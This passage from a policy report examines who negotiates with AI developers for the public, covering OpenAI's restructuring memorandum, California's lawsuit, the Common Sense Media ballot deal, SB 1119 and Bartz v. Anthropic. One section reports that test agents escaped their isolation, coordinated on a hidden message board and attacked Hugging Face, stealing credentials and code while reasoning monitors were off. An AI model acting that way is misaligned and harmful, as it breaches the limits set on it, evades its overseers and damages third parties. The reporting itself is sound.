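As of September 2026, the nonprofit also had no chief executive and no publicly known staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The memorandum probably isn't the reason, because paragraph 13 requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the nonprofit's board settle any disagreement. If the board decided that the committee needed 20 full-time engineers, the company would have to provide them, as long as that was reasonable. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the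 part that "ensures safety".

The memorandum protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain rated that commitment as kept. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, and the *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as removing safety from the mission. This complaint about the first year is weaker than it sounds, because the memorandum does not cover the wording of the tax filing.

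### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of experimental models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack, in which agents stole Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied some of its private code.

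OpenAI had missed several warnings, according to Not For Private Gain. The agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The monitors that read models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the attack, and by then Hugging Face had made it public.

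The committee's power to halt releases was little use here, because OpenAI hadn't released the models. Its wider approval right over safety might have helped, but only if someone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone did. The company later announced that the committee would oversee its investigation.

Not For Private Gain lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. Noncompliance would be difficult to prove because the rule binds directors, and the decision to resume testing on 7 July may never have reached them. A company can follow such a rule while its engineers make most of the important decisions.

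### California sues

California Attorney General Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta filed in the court that the memorandum names for disputes, but the case appears to rest on general law. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and a law against public nuisances. Its opening paragraphs do not mention the memorandum. Both laws also apply to companies that have not signed such a memorandum. That same month, four nonprofits sued OpenAI and four other AI developers under the Unfair Competition Law,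 in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

General law probably suits this case better. Bonta can try to prove that OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards were misleading, without proving what its directors were thinking. He can also seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. The maximum would be only $200,000 if a court counted 80 losses of control as the violations, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

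The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, the regular meetings and timely information promised in paragraph 18 didn't give Bonta's office what it needed.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack, and described its dealings with Bonta's office as constructive. He is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. But OpenAI may still have misled people about a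 problem its rivals share, and the court has yet to decide whether it did.

Other states are also pressing OpenAI. By June 2026, days after the company confidentially filed to go public, a group of 42 attorneys general was investigating it (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Eight attorneys general sued in October, focusing particularly on young users (Common Dreams, 2026, *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*). The planned share sale may give them all more leverage, because investors are likely to pay less for a company facing large lawsuits.

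### Whom does an attorney general answer to?

Voters elect Bonta and Jennings and can replace them, which gives them a mandate that testers and corporate trustees lack. But the mandate is broad and fairly weak on AI. A Californian choosing an attorney general may care mostly about crime or housing, and can't vote separately on the OpenAI deal. California and Delaware also have only about 40 million people combined, or one in every 200 people on Earth. Jennings's legal duty in this case extended to all of humanity, but people outside Delaware who think she obtained too little can't vote against her.

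The attorneys general's strongest leverage would be hard to use on another AI developer, because it existed only because OpenAI had started as a charity and wanted to restructure. Anthropic and Google didn't start as charities, so an attorney general would have to rely on general laws when dealing with them. Even with OpenAI, the two officials gave up much of their leverage when they agreed not to object to the restructuring.

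The officials had political reasons to value some concessions that do little for most of the affected public. California's memorandum opens with praise for OpenAI's thousands of jobs and its contribution of more than $1 billion a year to the state's economy. Its first numbered paragraph keeps the headquarters in California. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the headquarters commitment alongside those on safety and charitable assets. A politician who wants a large employer to stay has a reason not to push it too hard. Delaware has a similar problem because it earns much of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. Bonta's lawsuit a year later suggests these incentives didn't stop him from confronting OpenAI, but they may still have affected what he asked for in 2025.

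The public had little chance to influence the final terms. The coalitions could write letters, but the two offices negotiated with OpenAI in private, and nobody could vote on a draft as union members vote on a contract. Some of the most important details are still secret, including the text of the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority and of the contract that gives it an approval right. The memorandum entitles Bonta to a copy of that contract. If he or OpenAI published it, outsiders could see which decisions the committee can block.

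## Can an advocacy group or a class-action lawyer settle for people who had no say?

In January 2026, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit best known for its media ratings for parents, agreed with OpenAI on a proposed law for every child in California who uses a chatbot. Unlike the attorneys general who bargained with OpenAI, the group was not elected. Class-action lawyers aren't elected either, but a judge has to approve their settlements.

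### From a veto to a joint ballot measure

Common Sense Media sponsored *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025), a bill to ban offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit conversations with them. The bill defines companion chatbots as those that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, which is broad enough to cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

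OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, arguing that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children using these products. He promised to work with legislators on another bill the following year.

Common Sense Media then tried to bypass the governor with a ballot measure. Californians can put a proposed law directly to voters if they collect enough signatures, which in 2026 was 546,651. On 22 October the group filed a measure that included much of the vetoed bill, a ban on smartphones during the school day, and damages for children harmed by chatbots or social media. If voters had passed it, the governor could not have vetoed it and lobbyists could not have blocked it.

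OpenAI filed its own ballot measure on 5 December. It largely repeated SB 243, a California law from earlier that year that requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. Ballotpedia reported that OpenAI's measure and Common Sense Media's each contained a clause voiding the other, and the one with more votes would win. OpenAI could therefore have defeated Common Sense Media's measure without persuading anyone to vote against protecting children. If 60% of voters had approved Common Sense Media's measure and 62% had approved OpenAI's, only OpenAI's would have become law.

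On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was important for the company's "societal license to be able to operate". Common Sense Media avoided an expensive fight it might have lost. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Jim Steyer, would have preferred the legislature to act and spare everyone the cost of a campaign.

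Each side gave something up. CalMatters reported that Common Sense Media dropped the school phone ban and a rule keeping minors away from chatbots capable of erotic talk. It also gave up the damages in its original measure. OpenAI accepted age estimation, yearly independent audits and a ban on targeted advertising to children, none of which were in its own measure.

The text of the joint measure in the California Attorney General's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) is an amendment to OpenAI's December filing, and its legal proponent is the lawyer who submitted it. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it had written the measure. It may have written most of the words, but it had swapped its own measure for one filed on OpenAI's behalf.

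### Other groups object

Several organisations that had worked with Common Sense Media on earlier bills took no part in the negotiations. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI. He was also puzzled that Common Sense Media had compromised before the legislature started, since advocates usually open with a very strong proposal and compromise in the legislature.

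In a February letter to legislators, published by Common Cause (2026), the signatories warned that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections and objected to its narrow definition of harm. Bennett worried that the measure would be hard to change as the technology developed, since amending it would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

The backers probably stopped campaigning around March, though the date is hard to establish. The state cleared the measure for signature gathering on 10 February. In mid-March, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition letter asking OpenAI to "fully withdraw" it, which suggests that the backers had already paused the campaign but had not formally withdrawn the measure. By 1 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) described the effort as "on hold". The threat of a November vote ended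 by 25 June at the latest, the deadline to qualify for the ballot.

### What became law

Legislators were working on their own bill, SB 1119, which started from the ballot measure. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI.

The table compares the law with the two measures Common Sense Media had backed. The damages figures in the original come from MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, and the law's terms come from the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

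| Issue | Original measure | Joint measure | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Certain chatbots closed to under-18s | Companies estimate users' ages, with default safeguards if they can't | Companies determine users' ages or give everyone the main child protections |
| Harm | Foreseeable harm to a child, based on AB 1064 | Significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Also covers financial harm, severe psychological harm, privacy intrusions and illegal discrimination |
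| Families' right to sue | Yes, for $5,000 per violation up to $1 million per child, or triple the actual damages | Not under the new rules, though individuals could still use other state laws | Yes, for actual harm from breaches of certain duties |
| Audits | Independent audits | Every year, with full reports to the attorney general | By 2029 for existing chatbots, then every two years, with summaries to the attorney general |
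| Amendment | By voters, unless the measure allowed otherwise | Two-thirds of each house and the governor, and only to further its purposes | A simple majority of each house and the governor |

The definition of harm changed the most. Suppose a chatbot spends months telling a 14-year-old that it understands her better than her friends do, and she becomes severely depressed but never injures herself. Her depression would not have counted as "severe harm" under the joint measure, so the company wouldn't have had to look for that risk in its yearly assessment. The joint measure separately required companies to take reasonable steps against emotional dependence, but only the attorney general could have enforced that requirement.

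Under SB 1119, the company must assess the risk of severe psychological harm before releasing the chatbot. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming a special relationship with a child. If it failed to do so, the girl's parents could sue for her actual losses, provided her emotional harm amounted to serious distress.

SB 1119 also relies less on parents noticing a problem. The joint measure would have given parents tools to set time limits and control a chatbot's memory. Under the new law, memory of past conversations is off by default, and children are limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. The memory rule has some exceptions for users 16 and over.

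The age checks are stricter too. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies will mostly rely on an age bracket sent by the user's phone or app store. If no age bracket is available, for example because a child uses a web browser, the company needs another reasonable method. California's proposed rules wouldn't let it simply ask for a date of birth.

The joint measure was better on audits. It would have required one every year, given the attorney general the full report, and allowed the attorney general to share audit information with researchers. Under SB 1119, a company that launches a chatbot in 2027 might not face an audit for about two years, and companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The attorney general gets a summary and can request the full report, with the company's redactions, only "for cause".

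The joint measure was an ordinary statute, as its official title in the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) shows. Some news reports described it as an amendment to the state constitution, which would have been even harder to revise. Bennett's point about the two-thirds vote was still correct. SB 1119 is easier to strengthen than the joint measure, but also easier for a future legislature to weaken.

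### Did the ballot threat produce the law?

The threat of a ballot measure probably changed OpenAI's position. Its lobbyists fought AB 1064 in 2025, but a year later the company urged Newsom to sign a law with age checks, audits and a right for families to sue. It had offered most of the framework for that law in January, when it faced a popular ballot measure that Newsom couldn't veto. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 1119 builds on the joint measure.

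Other pressures pushed in the same direction, though. According to EPIC, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides or psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. Forty-two attorneys general wrote to the major AI companies in December 2025 about harm to children. Newsom had promised a new bill before Common Sense Media filed anything. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August, so when the bill passed, the company had already built some of what the law would require of its competitors.

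The legislature deserves most of the credit for the final terms. The wider definition of harm and the families' right to sue appeared after the joint measure stalled, and both addressed complaints from groups that Common Sense Media had left out of its negotiations. In public hearings, those groups could support the bill, oppose it or ask for changes. Voters would have decided whether the joint measure passed, but they could only have accepted or rejected all 13 pages.

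OpenAI could still bargain over SB 1119 at the end. The July version let families seek punitive damages, which the signed law doesn't mention. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, relaying a Politico report, describes amendments on 28 August that narrowed the situations in which families could sue. OpenAI's chief executive had tried to reach Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken, and nobody has shown that OpenAI caused the changes. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce had also been asking for a less burdensome bill.

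Families now can't sue under SB 1119 if a company sells their child's data or skips an audit. Public prosecutors can sue, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company negligently sold the data of 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million. Most of the duties start on 1 July 2027, so it is too early to know how well this works.

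The January deal between OpenAI and Common Sense Media gave families no rights they could enforce in court. The law gives them such rights and also applies to OpenAI's competitors, which a contract with OpenAI could not do.

### How a class action protects people who aren't in the room

The joint measure expressly preserved damages claims under other state laws only for a child acting "in an individual capacity", and not as part of a class. This matters a great deal for small claims. If a chatbot company had cost each of 50,000 families $2,000, no family could sensibly spend $200,000 on a lawyer to recover it. Together they would have a $100 million claim, which many lawyers would take for a share of the money. SB 1119 contains no similar exclusion of class actions.

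A settlement reached by the few people who bring a class action usually binds every member who doesn't opt out, including people who never opened the letter notifying them. Because silence counts as consent, US federal courts apply several safeguards when the class seeks money.

The judge must find that the people leading the case, and their lawyers, will adequately represent everyone else. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a huge asbestos settlement partly on this ground. The class included people who were already ill and wanted generous payments immediately, and people who had been exposed but were still healthy and needed the money to last for decades. Nobody had represented the two groups separately, so the court couldn't be confident that the deal was fair to both.

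Members must also get notice of the case and a chance to leave it and keep their right to sue on their own. Those who stay can object to a settlement, and the judge must decide whether it is fair, reasonable and adequate. The judge also sets the lawyers' fees, because a lawyer might otherwise accept a poor deal for the class in exchange for a quick payment.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest test of this process against an AI developer began in August 2024, when the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites.

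In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on books was fair use, which copyright law allows without the authors' permission. He also ruled that fair use did not cover Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies. After the ruling, the authors could demand little for the training, but damages for the piracy could have ruined Anthropic. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts reserved for wilful infringement. At the maximum, the books eventually covered by the settlement would have cost Anthropic about $72 billion.

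That September the two sides proposed a settlement of $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books, or

$1.5 billion ÷ 482,460 ≈ $3,100 per book.

An author will receive less than that. If the lawyers took 20%, about $2,500 per book would remain, and an author who split it equally with a publisher would get about $1,250.

The class consisted of authors, publishers and others who owned the relevant rights in a listed book. The book had to have a standard identifying number, and its owner had to have registered the copyright in the United States by certain deadlines. These conditions and the removal of duplicates reduced seven million copies to fewer than half a million books. A novelist in Kenya who never registered her book in the United States would get nothing, but she would keep any claim she had.

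Members who stayed in the class released their claims against Anthropic for what it had done with the listed books up to 25 August 2025, including training on them. They kept any claims about later conduct and about chatbot responses that reproduce their work. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files but didn't have to destroy or retrain any model.

At a hearing on 8 September, Judge Alsup refused to approve the deal because the lawyers hadn't finished the list of books or properly explained how members would make claims. He also worried that the lawyers would force the deal on authors. They came back with a final list and a clearer process, including one for disputes between authors and publishers. He gave preliminary approval on 25 September, which allowed the notices to go out. Authors could not be paid until members had been able to object and the settlement had received final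 approval.

The journalist John Carreyrou and several other writers sued Anthropic and five other AI companies separately that December, complaining that the settlement would give class members only about 2% of the legal maximum. The $3,000 on offer is 2% of the $150,000 maximum, but it is also four times the legal minimum, and a trial or an appeal might have left class members with much less. Carreyrou could leave the class, so he didn't have to accept its lawyers' judgement about that risk. A parent who disliked Common Sense Media's deal with OpenAI had no equivalent right.

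### Where the court's protection stops

These safeguards protect only people with a legal claim. Suppose a translator loses half her income because publishers now use Claude. If Anthropic pirated a book she owns the rights to, she might get a payment for the book. She would get nothing for the lost work, because losing customers to a cheaper competitor doesn't normally give anyone the right to sue. Judge Alsup could ask whether the settlement was fair to the class, but he couldn't add compensation for her lost income.

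The remedy is also mostly money for past conduct. Paying $3,100 for a book that would have cost perhaps $20 in a shop is a strong reason not to pirate books again, but not to stop training on them. Anthropic had already begun buying and scanning printed books, which Judge Alsup had also found to be fair use. Authors who wanted to refuse permission for training, or to be paid each time a company trained a new model, got neither.

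A settlement also can't do much for people whom a product hasn't harmed yet. A child who first uses a chatbot in 2028 has no claim to settle today, so a class-action lawyer can't negotiate a two-hour daily limit for her. The California legislature could impose that limit before she is harmed.

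## Who authorised these bargainers, and whom do they leave out?

California's parents never voted on whether Common Sense Media should negotiate with OpenAI for them, and most of them probably didn't know it was doing so. The group may still have represented them well, but political theorists disagree about whether that would be enough without their authorisation.

### Elected, accepted or self-appointed

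Most of the debate starts from Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which separates authorisation from accountability. Authorisation concerns how a representative got the position, while accountability concerns whether the people represented can punish the representative afterwards, usually by voting them out. A mandate, as this report has used the term so far, requires both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* points out that neither authorisation nor accountability gives a standard for judging how well a representative behaves. A union leader could win a fair election, face another one next year and still negotiate a terrible contract. Pitkin's own definition of representing is therefore about conduct: "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

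The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that punishment matters less if people choose a representative who already wants what they want. Her argument doesn't justify putting someone like Ben Bernanke on Anthropic's trust, because in her model the people represented choose their representative, and the public didn't choose Bernanke.

Saward (2006) argues in *The Representative Claim* that representation starts with a claim instead of an election. Would-be representatives describe a group so that they seem to be its natural spokespeople, and an audience accepts or rejects the description. Common Sense Media in effect claimed to speak for parents who wanted safer chatbots and would accept a compromise. OpenAI accepted this claim. Other child-safety groups disputed it, which Saward would call "reading back" the claim.

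A company can turn almost anyone into a spokesperson by inviting them to a meeting, so it is hard to decide whose acceptance counts. The philosopher Wendy Salkin distinguishes being treated as a spokesperson from being authorised as one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks an audience shouldn't treat someone as speaking for a group unless, among other conditions, that person knows enough about the group and has its authorisation, or would have it if the group were asked.

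Saward's later work *Making Representations* ties legitimacy to acceptance by "an appropriate constituency under certain conditions". OpenAI's acceptance does not meet that standard, because it is not evidence that parents agreed. The signatures needed to qualify the joint ballot measure would have been some evidence, but its backers gave up before it qualified.

Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* takes its title from a question *The Economist* asked in 2000 about charities and protest groups that claimed to act for the world's poor. Nobody elected Oxfam, but Montanaro thinks that doesn't settle whether it can represent the poor. Martin Luther King Jr. spoke for many people outside his congregation who had never voted for him. Governments also affect people abroad who can't vote in their elections, and a self-appointed representative may be the only one those people have.

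Montanaro also warns that such a group may increasingly feel that its duty is to its donors. If an advocacy group got half of its $20 million budget from one foundation, a phone call from that foundation might sway the group more than letters from 10,000 parents.

### Why almost everyone might deserve a say

According to the all-affected principle, people should be able to influence the collective decisions that affect them (Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*, 2024). The philosopher Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle applies more widely than it first appears to.

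Goodin would include everyone whom any possible outcome of a decision might affect. If only the people affected by the actual outcome had a claim to a say, nobody could know in advance who they were. Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to give its chatbot free to every school in Kenya. Under Goodin's rule, Kenyan pupils have a claim to a say even if the developer decides not to and nothing changes for them. A developer could offer a model anywhere, withhold it anywhere, or release one that is dangerous everywhere, so the rule covers almost everyone alive.

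Countries mostly let people vote according to where they live. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin (2024) argues that this made sense when people dealt mainly with their neighbours, but that distance was only ever a rough guide to how often and how deeply people affect one another. A student in Manila might now use, every day, a chatbot built in San Francisco and speak to her next-door neighbour once a month.

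Limiting the vote to people bound by a law wouldn't restore the old boundaries either, because states claim the right to prosecute foreigners for some acts committed abroad, such as counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that it defeats the principle's original purpose of showing where one electorate should stop and another begin. Angell and Huseby discuss one way to make a huge electorate more sensible in *The All Affected Principle* (2020), which is to weight votes by how much a decision affects each person. If a new translation tool saved each of 1,000 customers a little money and cost 50 translators their jobs, the customers might get one vote each and the translators 30 each. The translators would then win 1,500 to 1,000. But someone would have to choose that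 weight, and with 15 votes each the translators would lose.

Goodin also limits the principle to matters that people ought to settle by voting, and relies on other principles to identify those matters. An AI developer could reasonably argue that its chatbot's tone of voice isn't one of them. That argument is much weaker for the release of a model that could help someone make a virus.

A worldwide vote on each model isn't practical, but the principle still helps identify who is left out when a company and a bargainer reach a deal.

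### Who chose them, and who is missing?

| Bargainer | Who chose them | Who can remove them | Affected but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Members, who elect the leaders | Members, at the next election | Non-union workers, and the people an employer's AI is used on |
| Local governments | Local voters | Local voters | Neighbouring towns, and users of the models that run on the site |
| Random samples | A lottery among people who accept an invitation | Nobody, though the panel soon disbands | Everyone the lottery missed |
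| Outside testers | Their own boards, or ministers for government institutes | The same people; a developer can also end voluntary access | People facing harms that nobody tests for |
| Outside board members | The company at first, then often the sitting members | Trustees, directors or stockholders, depending on the company | Users, and workers whom AI replaces |
| Attorneys general | One state's voters | The same voters | People in every other state and country |
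| Advocacy groups | Founders and boards | Boards; donors can withdraw their money | Supporters of the cause who disagree with the deal |
| Class-action lawyers | A few plaintiffs, with a judge's approval | The judge; members can usually opt out when the claim is for money | People without a legal claim |

Of the bargainers in the table, only unions, local governments and attorneys general can be chosen and removed by the people they represent. Even then, that control can be weak, since fewer than 18% of eligible actors voted for their union's 2026 contract. The people in control also tend to be a small part of the affected public. DeepMind's staff could vote out a union leader who ignored their views on military AI, but almost none of the people METR hopes to protect can hold it accountable, even though it studies risks to everyone.

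### A lottery or an election?

The hardest choice is between bargainers who resemble the public and bargainers whom part of the public elected. For example, an AI developer willing to sign an agreement on how chatbots treat people in distress could negotiate with a random sample of Americans or with California's attorney general.

The sample's main advantage is that it looks like the country, though how closely depends on its size. The margin of error is roughly

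1 ÷ √(number of people),

or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 16 points for 40, the size of the Snohomish County assembly. If 55% of the public supported a proposal, there would be about a one-in-five chance that most of 40 randomly chosen people opposed it. Matching the sample to the population on age and education would help a little.

The participants also come to resemble the public less as they learn. After three weekends with experts, they may hold views that most people don't share. Learning makes their advice more valuable but weakens their claim to consent on everyone else's behalf, because the rest of the public hasn't heard the arguments. Pitkin objected that representation by resemblance leaves "no room for representation as accountability". If the sample agreed to give up families' right to sue, the families couldn't vote it out, and it would already have disbanded.

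Californians could at least vote out their attorney general, though a chatbot agreement would rarely decide an election. If the attorney general won the last election by 18 points, more than 9% of voters would have to switch sides over the agreement to change the result.

The attorney general still seems the better choice to sign the agreement. Signing means giving something up on other people's behalf, and at least some of those people should be able to punish the signer. A sample of the public is better suited to working out what people would want if they had time to study the subject.

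British Columbia combined the two methods. It asked a citizens' assembly, whose members held no office, to design a new electoral system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as lay citizens representing other citizens. The province then put the design to a referendum in 2005, where nearly 58% voted for it, just short of the 60% required. An attorney general could use part of this approach by showing a draft agreement to a random sample of the public and answering their objections before signing. Bonta and Jennings instead negotiated with OpenAI in private.

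### What may a bargainer concede?

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In February 2026, 63% held this view, 19% thought the pace was about right, 16% were unsure and 2% thought it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). A few months later, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly. Adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to think the pace was about right (28% compared with 18%).

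People in other countries may want something different from what the bargainer's own public wants. An American bargainer who won a year's delay to a new model might please most Americans but disappoint people abroad who were waiting to use it.

In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of Americans would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. Asked for their biggest concern, 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses. A town's negotiator might reasonably give up a promise of 20 jobs to protect residents from higher bills, but the people who wanted those jobs would lose out. Unions and residents disagreed in a similar way over Project Blue in Pima County.

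Following the majority doesn't always solve this. Suppose a bargainer can get one of three things from an AI developer: a year's delay, independent tests or a compensation fund. The public divides into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about disasters | Delay | Tests | Fund |
| Wants safe products soon | Tests | Fund | Delay |
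| Worried about losing work | Fund | Delay | Tests |

Two-thirds prefer delay to tests, two-thirds prefer tests to the fund, and two-thirds prefer the fund to delay. Whichever option the bargainer accepts, two-thirds would have preferred another.

People have long disputed whether representatives in such cases should act as delegates, who follow their constituents' wishes, or as trustees, who use their own judgement about what is best. Pitkin thought representatives could use their own judgement as long as they stayed responsive to their constituents' wishes. For a bargainer, this might mean announcing priorities before the talks, explaining each concession, and letting the people represented vote on the final deal. Voters would choose between one deal and no deal, which avoids the circle above.

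Some concessions need more than a majority's consent. If a deal gives every family better parental controls but takes away the right to sue from the few whose children are seriously harmed, nearly all of the benefit goes to families who give up very little. The families of seriously harmed children should have their own negotiator, for much the same reason that the Supreme Court wanted separate representation for the asbestos victims in *Amchem*. Common Sense Media made a similar concession when it dropped damages from its ballot measure, although families didn't yet have the right it gave up, and voters would have made the final decision.

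### A vote for people in other countries

Goodin proposes that people abroad should be able to vote on all of a country's laws if those laws affect them often and deeply enough. If only some kinds of law affect them that much, they should vote on just those. Federal countries already divide decisions this way, with some voters deciding local matters and a larger group deciding shared ones.

California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, would be a good candidate for giving people outside the state a say, because a disaster caused by one of those developers' models could hurt people anywhere. The state's rules on school phones would remain a matter for Californians.

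The main objection is that existing voters would lose most of their power. California has about 23 million registered voters. If 500 million adults abroad could also vote on its AI safety laws, Californians would hold about 4% of the votes. Goodin expects existing voters to resist this and compares them to the middle-class Britons who won the vote in 1832 and were then reluctant to share it.

Goodin is right that losing a privilege is a weak moral objection. But existing voters would have to approve the change, and it is hard to imagine Californians doing so. Many of the people abroad also live under governments that wouldn't let them vote freely. A more realistic version might give them a formal right to comment on such laws and require legislators to reply, but this would only be consultation.

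### Children and future people

Goodin's proposal wouldn't help children, who can't vote even in their own country. Adults have to bargain for them, and a respectable tradition supports this. Pitkin explains that for the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, an interest had an "objective, impersonal, unattached reality". On this view, an adult can represent a child's interest in safety without asking the child.

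That works well for a five-year-old but less well for a 15-year-old, who may want to ask a chatbot about something she can't discuss with her parents. Parents' groups have little reason to bargain for her privacy from parents. Nor can teenagers vote on the rules: a 14-year-old who dislikes those California adopted in 2026 can't vote against the people responsible until 2030. Negotiators could at least ask teenagers what they want before agreeing rules for them.

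Future people can't be consulted. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that excluding them doesn't breach the all-affected principle, because we can't affect people who will live several generations from now. There is a well-known argument for this counterintuitive claim. On this argument, affecting someone means making their life better or worse than it would have been. A major technology changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after several generations different people will have been born. Someone born in 2200 couldn't complain that she would have been better off without AI, because without it she would never have existed.

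Even if this is right, it only shows that future people have no claim to a vote. It would still be wrong to release a model that was going to shut down hospitals in 2200, whoever the patients turned out to be.

Saward mentions theorists who want stewards or proxies to represent future generations. An AI developer could give such a proxy a seat on its board, but the people represented could never dispute what the proxy said about them. One proxy could argue that people in 2200 need AI to be developed quickly because it will cure diseases, and another that they need it banned because it might kill their ancestors. The best available check is probably to make both argue their cases in public.

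## How do companies gain influence over those who bargain with them?

Even a bargainer the public has chosen can end up serving the company it bargains with. Scholars call this capture and have mostly studied it in government regulators. The best-known account is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argues that regulation is usually something an industry acquires, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

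In one of his examples, American railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. A truck does the same damage to the road either way, so the obvious explanation is that the states were protecting the railways.

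Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people diagnose capture too readily. They count regulation as captured only if it repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They call a benefit to the industry alone "deeply insufficient for a judgment of capture", because an industry can also benefit from a rule by coincidence, through a mistake, or as a side effect of protecting the public.

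Very few cases would meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the closest is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which let no new major airline start between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article. Even there, they find the industry's role hard to prove. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls their definition "exceptionally demanding", mainly because the public interest is so hard to define.

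The distinction between weak and strong capture is easier to apply to a bargainer. Under weak capture, the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. If an independent group could win $10 million for a town and a weakly captured one wins $6 million, the town is still $6 million better off than with no deal. But if the company uses that deal to avoid talking to the independent group, the town gets $4 million less than it could have.

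### A test for deals

A claim of capture depends on what would have happened otherwise, as Engstrom (2013) points out. For a bargainer, good starting points for comparison are what it demanded before it began dealing with the company and what the law already required. If the deal falls well short of the demand and adds little to the law, the next step is to look for how the company could have influenced the bargainer.

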